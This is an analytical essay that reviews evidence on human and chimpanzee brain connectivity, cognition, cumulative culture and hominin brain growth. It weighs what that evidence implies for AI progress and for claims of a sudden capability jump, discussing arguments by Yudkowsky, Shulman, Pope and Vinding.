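*Evolutionary expansion of connectivity between multimodal association areas in the human brain* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2019) compared the brain wiring of 57 women and 20 female chimpanzees. The study used diffusion MRI, which infers the paths of nerve fibres from the movement of water, to map connections between 72 matching areas. The overall pattern was similar in the two species, and the strengths of their connections had a correlation of 0.69.

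The differences between humans and chimpanzees were in which connections mattered most. Ardesch and colleagues measured each connection's centrality, roughly the share of the shortest routes through the network that use it. They also measured modularity, which is how much a network divides into tightly connected groups. The table gives medians. In its last column, values further from zero mean less overlap between the two species.

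| Measure | Humans | Chimpanzees | Difference | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality of links between multisensory association areas | 0.0203 | 0.0174 | +17% | 0.66 |
| Centrality of links between primary sensory and motor areas | 0.0276 | 0.0480 | −43% | −0.70 |
| Modularity of the network | 0.463 | 0.457 | +1% | 0.34 |
| Strength of links from two frontal language areas to other language areas | 0.80 | 0.71 | +13% | 0.31 |
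| Strength of links from those two areas to the rest of the brain | 1.01 | 1.13 | −11% | −0.74 |

Ardesch and colleagues also found 33 connections that appeared in at least 60 per cent of the humans and in none of the chimpanzees. Only three showed the reverse pattern. The 33 connections had a median length of 74 mm, about twice that of the shared ones, and contributed about 1.5 times as much to the efficiency of the network. Nine of them linked areas involved in language.

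These results support a shift towards connecting association areas, but they don't show what caused it. Because the comparison covers only two species, a connection missing in chimpanzees could be one that their lineage lost. Diffusion MRI can also miss fibres, especially very long or very short ones. Ardesch and colleagues also could not tell whether the differences exceed what a larger primate brain would have anyway.

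*Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate Brain* partly answers that last question with data from more species, whose brains span a 350-fold range of sizes. Larger primate brains are less connected overall, and their connections are more clustered, so the small increase in human modularity may be an effect of size. The additional long connections in humans are harder to explain this way, because long-range connections decline the most as brains grow. Mars, Passingham and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary Specializations of Human Association Cortex*, argue that human association cortex is larger than would be expected in an ape brain of the same size, and that it has new or expanded areas and connections.

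### The arcuate fasciculus

The best candidate for a specific change in the brain's connections is the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links language areas in the temporal and frontal lobes. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* compares humans, chimpanzees and macaques. It reports that connections differ most in an area in the middle of the temporal lobe, mainly because the human arcuate extends into it. Other pathways have also changed. Radboud University's *Connectivity of language areas unique in the human brain* describes a wider expansion of language areas' connections than researchers had expected.

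But the human arcuate fasciculus evolved from an existing pathway. In *Primate auditory prototype in the evolution of the arcuate fasciculus* (2020), Balezeau and colleagues identified a corresponding pathway from the auditory cortex in monkeys and apes. It therefore probably existed in the common ancestor of humans and macaques, about 25 million years ago. In *What is special about the human arcuate fasciculus?* (2019), Eichert and colleagues tested whether cortical expansion alone could explain the human version. They stretched a map of the macaque cortex to human proportions and found that the human tract reached areas the stretched map did not predict. This is some of the best evidence against a pure scaling account, though a comparison with macaques doesn't show that the whole change happened in hominins.

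The prefrontal cortex may contain a similar case. *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition in other primates* describes a human area whose pattern of connections resembles those of two macaque areas combined. But *Comparative Analysis of the Macroscale Structural Connectivity in the Macaque and Human Brain* finds that several other prefrontal regions have kept much of their wiring since the human and macaque lineages separated.

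### Is greater capacity enough?

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that humans needed no new specialised ability. They think evolution increased how much information the whole brain can store, and pass between its systems, in a given time. Apes have some success with social reasoning, analogy, tool use and symbols, but tend to fail when a task involves more items or steps.

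A small gain in memory can let someone recognise new kinds of pattern. Someone who can remember only three items can't recognise that ABAB is a repeating pair. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this idea with a computer model that searches for the shortest program able to produce a sequence. For sequences of fewer than four or five items, the program was generally no shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner would have memorised the sequence without finding a rule. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also requires holding four items in mind.

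Studies have found large differences between species even on simple tasks. To pick the odd object out of three with 90 per cent accuracy, monkeys needed 3,508 trials, chimpanzees 2,208 and children aged three to five only 203. In another project, a bonobo and a child both learned to use a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. But after a year of practice, chimpanzees could recall the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people.

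Greater capacity would explain these results, but so would children's language and the human teaching they have had, if these speed up learning, as they could. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that denser cortex provides the extra capacity, yet neuron counts indicate that density, if anything, falls as primate brains get larger. Capacity also doesn't determine when people will use it. According to *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, hunter-gatherers in Central Europe made sequences of signs with about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing that appeared some 35,000 years later.

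Because the definition of capacity includes the flow of information between systems, a brain that gained only better connections would also have gained capacity. The theory is therefore a rival to the "connecting" explanation only if capacity means storage.

### The cost of white matter

Werbos and Wack (2026) argue in *Beyond scaling* that scaling up the same brain architecture was not enough. They divide vertebrate intelligence into four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean, the group that includes whales and dolphins) and argue that each handles the brain's feedback signals with a different architecture. In their scheme, rodents learn only from their own experience. Primates can also learn by watching, through mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Humans save energy with neurons that have fewer ion channels, and may use that energy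 for long-range connections. Cetaceans have a rearranged cortex.

They argue that larger brains need disproportionately more white matter because grey matter is a thin folded sheet, while the white matter connecting its parts has to fill the space beneath. Across 59 mammal species, white matter volume is proportional to grey matter volume raised to the power of 1.23, so ten times as much grey matter comes with about 17 times as much white matter. White matter volume is less than 7 per cent of grey matter volume in the smallest insect-eating mammals and almost 80 per cent in whales and elephants.

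Primates partly avoid this problem. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume*, found that a smaller share of cortical neurons send fibres through the white matter in primates than in rodents with similar numbers of cortical neurons. Werbos and Wack give exponents of 1.08 for primates and 2.01 for rodents for the growth of white matter volume with the number of cortical neurons. With ten times as many neurons, a primate would need about 12 times as much white matter and a rodent about 100 times as much.

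As hominin brains grew, they needed more white matter per unit of grey matter, but the increase was probably too modest to require a new architecture. If white matter scales with grey matter to the power of 1.23, as it does across mammals in general, the 3.8-fold difference in cortical grey matter between chimpanzees and humans would require 5.2 times as much white matter, or 36 per cent more per unit of grey matter. Exponents estimated from primates alone are lower. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate Brain* gives 1.10 and *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* gives about 1.17, which would make the increase 14 to 25 per cent.

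The four levels have weaker support. Mice can learn to fear a place by watching another mouse receive shocks there, so rodents do not learn only from their own experience. The reduction in ion channels may predate hominins, and nobody has measured whether the energy saved went into white matter. Werbos and Wack also compare the resources white matter needs to the computation transformers need to let every piece of text interact with every other. But that computation grows with the length of the text rather than the number of parameters, so it is a loose parallel to the resources a bigger brain needs.

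### Is connecting a third option?

"Connecting" describes a result that several kinds of change could produce, so it is not a separate alternative to scaling and new algorithms. Each possible cause predicts something different:

| What connected the abilities | Kind of change | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of association cortex | Scaling | Human connections follow the trend across monkeys and apes of different brain sizes |
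| Genes that extended particular pathways | Architecture: wiring | Human pathways depart from that trend, and human gene variants alter them |
| Language | Learned content | People can combine certain abilities only after learning the relevant words |
| A new way of integrating information | Architecture: algorithm | Humans combine abilities better than apes even where connections and memory are equal |

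Current evidence favours a mixture of scaling and modest changes in wiring. Brain size explains some of the differences between human and chimpanzee networks, but the arcuate fasciculus seems to have changed more than size predicts. Extending an old pathway is a change of architecture, but a much smaller one than evolving a new learning rule. A new algorithm is also possible.

Differences between individuals could help separate the effects of connectivity from those of brain size. Van Den Heuvel, Ardesch and colleagues (2023), in *Human and chimpanzee shared and divergent neurobiological systems*, compared brain connections with cognitive test scores in 45 chimpanzees and in humans. Chimpanzees with higher scores had relatively strong connections in networks that are also linked to cognitive ability in people. If that held among chimpanzees with brains of the same size, it would suggest that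 connectivity matters independently of brain size.

A behavioural experiment could test whether chimpanzees are limited by storage or by the connections between their abilities. Researchers could give them three equally familiar puzzles with the same number of items. One would require only social information, one only physical information, and one both. If storage is the limit, the mixed puzzle should be no harder than the others. If chimpanzees can solve the social and physical puzzles but consistently fail the mixed one, the limit is more likely to be in connecting the two abilities or combining the information they provide.

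## How much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is culture?

Most of what humans achieve beyond chimpanzees depends on cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations until it exceeds what any one of them could discover. The gap between what one human and one chimpanzee can work out alone is much smaller, and is better evidence about brain design. But culture and individual ability are hard to separate, because a brain must be able to absorb culture to benefit from it.

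### Individuals and species

Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but no human could have done it alone. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) points out that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and much better at sharing knowledge. He compares dividing the credit among these causes to dividing a known return between the stocks and bonds in a portfolio, where the more the stocks earned, the less the bonds can have earned. Likewise, the more of the Moon landing we credit to numbers and communication, the less we can credit to larger brains and better algorithms.

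The portfolio comparison is too simple in one respect, because the effects of these causes multiply. If, for illustration, humans were individually twice as capable as chimpanzees and sharing knowledge multiplied their achievements by a thousand, their total advantage would be a factor of 2,000. Neither cause would have a definite share of that total, but the direct gain from better brains would be only a factor of two.

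History suggests that culture's factor is very large, since writing, metalworking and engines all came after human brains had stopped growing.

### Toddlers and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known attempt to measure the gap between individual humans and chimpanzees. The study tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees (average age ten) and 32 orangutans (average age six). The children could talk but were years away from school. Each child and ape did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing tools. The social tasks involved copying a solution, using gestures and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

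Herrmann and colleagues compared two hypotheses. If humans simply have greater general intelligence, children should do better on both kinds of task. If humans are specialised for learning from other people, young children should be ahead mainly on the social tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
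| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

The averages hide large differences on individual tasks. Chimpanzees were much better than children at using a stick to reach a reward (74 per cent against 23), while children were better at inferring from a noise where a reward was hidden (85 against 61). Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Social learning alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tasks, and it was tested with only three trials per participant.

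Some primatologists thought such comparisons were unfair. Christophe Boesch objected that researchers used human demonstrators even when testing apes, as Kalan and Tennie (2026) recount in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, add that the children, unlike most of the apes, had grown up with pointing and other human gestures. They note that in an earlier experiment on pointing, the two apes raised by humans did about as well as the children.

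Later tests answered some of these objections. Kalan and Tennie report that apes did not start copying actions when the demonstrator was another ape, and that children still copied when researchers tested them behind bars. They do not consider the question settled. Upbringing remains the hardest factor to rule out, because growing up among people is part of what makes children good at these tasks.

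The equal scores on physical tasks are weaker evidence than they seem. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer gave the same tests to macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, 2012). Either monkeys are as capable as apes in these respects, or the tests are too coarse to detect the difference.

*Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) compared 48 children with 49 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages, from about two to four. At two, the children and apes did equally well on physical tasks, but by four the children were ahead and the apes had not improved. The children already led on social tasks at two, and that lead grew. Language and teaching might explain why the children pulled ahead on physical tasks, but so might their maturing brains. Equal performance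 on physical tasks at two and a half therefore doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees would be equal without culture.

### Cumulative culture as a threshold

Knowledge builds up only when a population gains it faster than it loses it. Suppose each generation forgets 5 per cent of its techniques and invents new ones equal to 4 per cent of the total, so the stock of techniques shrinks by 1 per cent per generation. If invention rises to 6 per cent, the stock grows by 1 per cent per generation and doubles about every 70 generations. A small improvement in learning or invention can turn decline into sustained growth without any sudden jump in what individuals can do.

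Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, derived a threshold of this kind for a single skill, such as making nets:

1. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation.
2. Most copies are worse than the original. The typical shortfall is α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn.
3. Learners' results vary, by an amount β. Through luck or experiment, a few learners do better than the person they copied.
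4. The more learners there are (N), the better the best of them is likely to be, and the next generation copies that person.

The change in average skill per generation is then:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). A fairly easy skill with α/β = 5 needs about 83 learners, and a harder one with α/β = 8 needs about 1,700. A population of 800 learners would get better at the easy skill while gradually losing the hard one.

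### Did Tasmania lose technology?

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. Tasmanians had lost some technologies they once had. At one site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3:1 seven thousand years ago to 15:1 three thousand years later, and bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which the model allows for simpler skills. Henrich estimated that about 800 Tasmanians were potential learners of any given skill.

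Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. Henrich replied that people in the colder climate of Tierra del Fuego used bows, nets and sewn clothing. The evidence for the most striking loss, fishing, is also uncertain. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered.

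Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticised the model itself, arguing that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents and that population size has no effect if they learn only from them. They also argued that a group losing a skill could practise more rather than switch to something simpler. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that learners usually start with their parents and later copy more successful people. In the model, copying parents most of the time slows the change but does not alter the threshold. Henrich's side has the stronger argument here, since its conclusion fails only if nobody ever copies the most skilled. Vaesen himself had found in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) that the model's results largely held under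 more conservative assumptions.

The evidence from other populations and from experiments is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger groups had more varied and complex tools in a sample of 40 farming and herding societies. However, *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that some small populations have kept very complex technologies. Henrich and colleagues cite several laboratory experiments in which larger groups accumulated more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made progress over the generations when they saw paper planes by one earlier participant, and made none when they saw planes by two or four. The same paper cites a review that disputes any overall decline in Tasmania, since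 people there still made stone tools, clothes and canoes.

Population size may therefore matter less than Henrich proposed, and Tasmania is a doubtful example of loss. But the argument about AI depends only on a weaker claim, that people with the same kind of brain can have very different technologies. The contrast between Tasmania and mainland Australia supports that claim whether Tasmanians lost the missing tools or never developed them.

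### One-time gains

If humans pulled ahead by learning to accumulate knowledge, the same leap may not be available again. Yudkowsky worked through this possibility as a chain of arguments and replies:

1. Much of the human advantage comes from language and numbers, so the gain from better brains may be smaller than the Moon landing suggests.
2. But communication isn't enough. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra.
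3. Even so, the ability to accumulate knowledge may be a threshold that a species crosses only once. Further improvements to the brain would then bring no second leap of that size.
4. Humans may be barely over the threshold. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and transfer whole skills.
5. The first small step may still bring most of the benefit. Going from no accumulation to 1 per cent could multiply a civilisation's achievements far more than going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent.
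6. If so, it is hard to explain why the printing press, which only improved on speech and writing, seems to have had such large effects.

He found a second possible threshold, generality, less convincing. On this view, any mind that can reason abstractly can eventually understand anything, so there is nothing further to gain. He noted that many people try and fail to learn linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, they could simulate a mathematician's brain by hand and still not understand the subject themselves.

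The strongest case against a similar jump in AI combines the two thresholds. On this view, humans are ahead of chimpanzees because there are many of them, they share knowledge and they can think abstractly, and each of these advantages can be gained only once. Yudkowsky noted that every gain is in some sense a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. He accepted that hominins had crossed thresholds, but was "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past".

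This is a good reason not to treat human ability as an upper limit. It is a weaker reason to expect a leap at any particular point, because human evolution provides no evidence of how hard it is to reach a threshold that hominins never crossed. It also applies more to progress beyond human level than to the last algorithmic steps towards it.

### Does AI have a stored advantage?

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that human progress accelerated because culture preserved learning that had previously been lost at death, which let humans use an advantage they had already built up. In his view, individual ability rose smoothly as hominin brains grew or became more efficient, so the only sudden change was in how much learning survived.

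AI developers do not waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into a few large training runs, rather than running millions of small ones and discarding the results. They often train new models from scratch, but each new model uses much more compute than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so reusing their learning perfectly would save little compute. Pope also describes an AI method that nested one learning process inside another, as evolution did. It used 10 to 40 times more compute on the inner process, but later researchers removed nearly all of that and got about the same performance.

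Pope's explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured whether individual ability rose smoothly, and fossil skulls can't settle it.

AI could also have a different kind of untapped advantage in what models work out during use. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, so it may have to solve the same problem again in the next conversation, and many copies can repeat the same discoveries. If developers found a reliable way to pool what all the copies learn, progress could speed up suddenly, much as it did when humans began to accumulate knowledge. Yudkowsky's point about AI systems transferring whole skills suggests how large the gain might be.

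There are two reasons to expect a smaller jump than the human one. Developers can already save useful outputs and train later models on them, so some of this learning survives. And much of what the copies work out is probably repetitive or already in the training data. The remaining advantage depends on how much new knowledge AI systems produce and then lose, and that amount could grow as they do more research. Pope suggests that a fast takeoff could come from AI systems gathering their own training data, as well as from AI systems doing AI research.

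### The chimpanzee analogy

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding argues that most of the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans arose after early humans appeared, through culture. He attributes the human lead to symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology, both of which humans were the first to develop. A later mind can improve on both but can't introduce them again. He therefore thinks it is misleading to predict, as people often do, that advanced AI will stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, and he doesn't expect an improvement to one machine's "brain" to have a comparable effect on its own.

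Vinding also disputes that all humans are close together on the scale of possible ability. Chess computers took more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997. The highest human rating is 2,882. He cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3,600, which would put the best player much closer to perfection than to a beginner, who might rate 300. But chess has fixed rules and a best possible result, and Vinding acknowledges that it can't represent ability in general. Science and engineering may leave much more room to surpass the best humans.

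His historical point is stronger than his claim that the leap can't be repeated. Whether a change counts as a step from zero to one depends partly on how we describe it. Printing was an improvement on writing, but also the first way to make thousands of identical books. Minds that could copy themselves might likewise count as a better form of communication or as something new.

### What culture's share implies for AI

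The more of the gap culture explains, the less evidence the gap provides about the last algorithmic steps in AI. If individual ability explains most of it, a few million years of changes to an ape's brain greatly improved its reasoning. That would support the view that an AI system with most of the right design could be close to a large gain. If culture explains most of it, the rapid change was mainly in how knowledge accumulated. Language models already train on much of that knowledge, so they can't get the same boost from acquiring it again.

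The evidence best fits a combination of individual ability and culture, in which modest changes in ability made cumulative culture possible. Culture alone was not enough, since the bonobo that learned to use a keyboard of symbols made far less progress than the child. But once people could learn well enough from one another, their achievements grew enormously without a matching change in their brains. Culture may also have made larger brains more useful, so even the difference in individual ability could be partly a result of culture.

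On this reading, a small change in design can have very large consequences, as Yudkowsky argues. But the size of those consequences is a poor measure of how much the design changed or how hard the change was to find. To learn about the last algorithmic steps, we would need to know what humans gained as individual learners, which we can't infer from the Moon landing.

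## What does the growth of hominin brains say about better algorithms?

The growth of hominin brains is good evidence of natural selection, but it doesn't show whether better algorithms caused the growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that they were a large part of the cause. Organs can change size quickly, but brains grew slowly, so he thought their design was probably changing too. Better algorithms could also have let smaller brains do the same work. Since brains grew instead, he inferred that the improvements had made extra size more valuable. He also saw no sign that progress became harder towards the end. The fossils support the premise that brains grew slowly, but the conclusion about algorithms is much less secure, because energy that was easier to obtain or a greater benefit from thinking would also have enlarged the brain.

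### Slow growth and changing design

Yudkowsky argued that if a human brain were just an *Australopithecus* brain made four times larger, it would probably have taken much less time to evolve, since strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly. He concluded that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic".

Fossil skulls can be used to check the premise about speed. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls covering the last 3.2 million years. He measured change in standard deviations, which describe how much individuals in a population typically vary. One standard deviation in living people's brain size is about 10 per cent of the average. Over the whole series, brains grew by about 13 standard deviations in 128,000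 generations, or roughly 0.0001 per generation. Rates are much higher when measured over shorter intervals. Gingerich extrapolated to a single generation and estimated a typical change of 0.15 standard deviations, which is about the median measured in living populations of many species.

If hominin brains had grown by 0.15 standard deviations every generation, their full evolutionary increase in size would have taken about 90 generations, or little more than 2,000 years. At a hundredth of that pace, it would have taken about 220,000 years. Populations could not have sustained the faster pace, since much of the change from one generation to the next is later reversed. But actual growth was more than a thousand times slower than the faster pace, so Yudkowsky was right that selection could have enlarged the brain much sooner.

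Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, estimate that the long-run growth of hominin brains required a hominin with a 10 per cent larger brain to leave only about 0.1 per cent more offspring. The typical figure for selection on body traits in wild animals is about 3 per cent. (The 0.1 per cent figure may be too high, because converting the long-run rate in the way they converted the one-generation rate gives about 0.01 per cent.) Random drift is an unlikely explanation, with a probability between 0.05 and 2 per cent in their two tests. They conclude that selection was involved, but that the growth doesn't give "so much as a wisp of a clue" about why larger brains went with more offspring.

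They think hominin brains probably kept up with an optimal size that rose slowly. Yudkowsky's inference is weak here because changes in diet, climate or social life could have moved that optimum, as could changes in brain design. Whether the rise was slow also depends on the comparison. *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes* reports that human skulls changed about twice as much as they would have if all apes had evolved at the same rate.

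Yudkowsky also drew a safer conclusion, that hominin evolution is evidence against the claim that each steady gain in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power. Some people use this claim to argue that very rapid AI progress is unlikely. Hominins went from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* without anything like a hundredfold increase in brain size. The conclusion holds whether the gains came from size, algorithms or both. However, it applies to brains, and an AI architecture might get less from each increase in scale.

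### Why didn't better algorithms shrink the brain?

Yudkowsky's second argument starts from the brain's running cost, which is about a fifth of the body's energy:

1. The body can spend energy on any organ. If an extra unit produced more offspring when spent on the immune system than on the brain, selection would move energy out of the brain until the two returns were about equal.
2. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20 per cent.
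3. If extra thinking is of little use, selection will favour keeping the saving, and the brain will shrink.
4. Hominin brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been useful and larger brains must have been able to supply it.
5. The improvements in algorithms must therefore have raised the return on further brain tissue.

Economists call the equivalent effect the Jevons paradox, where using a resource more efficiently can increase total spending on it. More efficient bulbs will save money for someone whose rooms are already bright enough, but the bill can go up if cheaper light makes it worth lighting places that used to be dark.

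The argument rests on the assumption that algorithms improved. If they didn't, brains could still have grown because thinking had become more useful or energy easier to get. Even if they did, another cause might have accounted for most of the growth. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his reasoning gives almost no quantitative information. He also pointed out that the return on brain size depends on both how much ability a larger brain adds and how many more offspring that ability leads to. Greater ability doesn't always lead to more offspring; the mathematician John von Neumann, his example of extreme intelligence, had one child.

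The recent shrinkage of the human brain raises a further problem. *Cross-Modality Information Transfer* proposes that symbolic thinking allowed people to process only the essentials of what they perceived, so the brain could shed tissue it no longer needed. That would mean a better algorithm made the brain smaller, whereas on Yudkowsky's account better algorithms had made it larger. They could both be true if the benefit of extra thinking levelled off, a possibility Yudkowsky raised in a footnote. But then neither growth nor shrinkage is evidence of better algorithms unless something else shows that they improved. Brains have also shrunk in some bats, elephants and hippopotamuses. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* attributes some of these decreases to island dwarfism and suggests that others were probably due to changes in what the animals needed to do.

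### Can a scaled-up chimpanzee brain have better algorithms?

Elsewhere in the same paper, Yudkowsky wrote that human brains "look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains". This seems to contradict his view that the main differences are algorithmic, especially as he thought selection on hominin brains might have been unusually intense. Competition between two humans depends more on their brains than competition between two scorpions does. He considered whether selection on brains had been a thousand times stronger since *Homo erectus*. One might expect millions of years of such pressure to produce a largely new organ.

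He answered that stronger selection can't speed up everything. Some mutations are useful only after others have spread, so evolution must build complex machinery in sequence, and hominins had only a few hundred thousand generations. But small, independent improvements can spread at the same time, so humans could have many adjustments to their neurons and circuits while keeping almost the same large-scale anatomy.

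This makes his two claims consistent, but it also means that his better algorithms can only be many shallow changes to an inherited design, perhaps like the genes that slow the development of connections between neurons. That supports the first premise of the argument about AI, that most of the design existed before humans did. But researchers might not find similar changes easily, because a change can be small in a genome and still be hard to think of.

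### Shulman's reply

In his 2021 dialogue with Yudkowsky, Shulman suggested that brain size, learning time and motivation might explain much of the variation in ability without any new algorithm. He began with differences among living people. Brain volume correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.3 to 0.4, after correction for measurement error in the tests. Squaring the correlation shows that the two share only 9 to 16 per cent of their variation. The genetic correlation, which measures how far the same gene variants influence both, was 0.24 in the study he cited, so they share about 6 per cent of their genetic variation.

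Most of the genetic variation in ability must therefore come from something other than brain volume. Shulman suggested that some consists of harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet removed. Other variants might affect how long childhood lasts, how much attention people give to abstract ideas rather than their immediate surroundings, or how motivated they are to follow a long chain of thought. He compared these to a machine learning model's size, its experience and its reward function, which defines what it learns to pursue. He leaned towards this view but said nobody had conclusively shown it.

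Brain size explains little of the difference in ability between living people, but it could still explain much of the difference between species. Living people's brains differ little in size, whereas a threefold increase amounts to about 11 standard deviations. If the relationship among living people held over that range, a correlation of 0.3 would imply a gain of 3.3 standard deviations in ability, or about 50 IQ points. The genetic correlation would imply about 40. Nobody knows whether the relationship extends that far, and some of the correlation may come from childhood nutrition or illness, as Yudkowsky noted. He used the correlation to make the narrower point that a 25 per cent increase in brain size can't be enough by itself, because some people have brains that much larger than average without being superintelligent.

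Shulman also considered why other animals with large brains didn't develop human-like intelligence. They presumably gain less from being clever, but this is not an obvious explanation, because larger animals could run a human-sized brain on a much smaller share of their energy. Among people, the correlation between IQ and success at work may be 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, but only about 0.2 for simple manual labour, and an animal that grazes or has no hands presumably gains even less. Shulman guessed that elephants and orcas might benefit four to ten times less than humans. But elephants weigh about 40 times as much as people, and orcas more than 60 times.

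Shulman told Yudkowsky that he had shared Yudkowsky's concern about evolution, and that the explanations he had investigated "still are not fully satisfying". He thought that to find better ones, researchers would need to know what the gene variants unrelated to brain volume do and how they have changed over time. Yudkowsky's side would need the same information, since those variants could include improvements to the brain's algorithms.

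### A model of the best brain size

A simple model shows why brain size can't settle the dispute. It is an illustration, and none of its values are estimates for hominins. Let the net benefit of a brain, measured in offspring, be:

W = a·v·B^α − c·B

Here B is brain size, a is the quality of the brain's algorithms, v is the payoff to thinking and c is the cost of each unit of brain. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of brain adds less than the one before. Selection favours the size at which the next unit would bring in exactly what it costs:

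1. A little more brain adds benefit at the rate α·a·v·B^(α−1) and cost at the rate c.
2. At the best size these are equal: α·a·v·B^(α−1) = c.
3. Rearranging gives B^(1−α) = α·a·v/c.
4. The best size is therefore B* = (α·a·v/c)^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5, the best size is proportional to the square of a·v/c, so a brain three times as large requires a·v/c to rise by a factor of only about 1.7, the square root of three. Each row of the table produces the same increase.

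| Main cause | Algorithm quality (a) | Payoff to thinking (v) | Cost of brain (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | × 1.73 | unchanged | unchanged |
| More useful thinking | unchanged | × 1.73 | unchanged |
| Cheaper brains | unchanged | unchanged | × 0.58 |
| Some of each | × 1.20 | × 1.20 | × 0.83 |

All four cases would leave skulls of the same size. Even if better algorithms were the only cause of the growth, we couldn't calculate the improvement without knowing α. Tripling brain size would require algorithms 2.4 times as good if α were 0.2, but only 1.25 times as good if it were 0.8. And if thinking became useful enough, or the burden of a large brain fell enough, brains could have tripled in size while the algorithms got slightly worse.

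The exponent α might also have changed. If culture gave large brains more to learn, the returns on size would have diminished more slowly. If we count the ancestral brain as one unit and start from α = 0.5, raising α to 0.7 would triple the best size with no change in a, v or c.

The formula also assumes the Jevons effect, in which better algorithms favour larger brains because they make every unit of brain more productive and extra thinking always benefits the animal. If an animal needed only a fixed amount of thinking, better algorithms would instead favour a smaller brain. With α = 0.5, a 20 per cent improvement in algorithms would let its brain shrink by about 31 per cent.

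More detailed models have a similar difficulty. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a simulation in which females divide their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body as they grow. Their brains acquire skills that help them get more energy. The simulated population goes from *Australopithecus*-sized brains to brains the size of those of six *Homo* species when only two sets of conditions change: the mix of challenges they face in getting food, and how quickly the returns on learning diminish. For *Homo sapiens*, 60 per cent of the challenges are individual, 30 per cent are cooperative and 10 per cent involve competition between groups. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles suggest that culture could have kept the returns on learning high by giving skilled people more to learn, though a better learning algorithm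 might have had the same effect.

The simulation also challenges the assumption, made by both the simple model and Yudkowsky's argument, that selection acts on brain size itself. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, explains that selection in the simulation acts only on fertility. Brains grow because the genes that increase fertility later in life also tend to enlarge the brain. If hominins evolved this way, brain growth would be a poor measure of the benefit of thinking.

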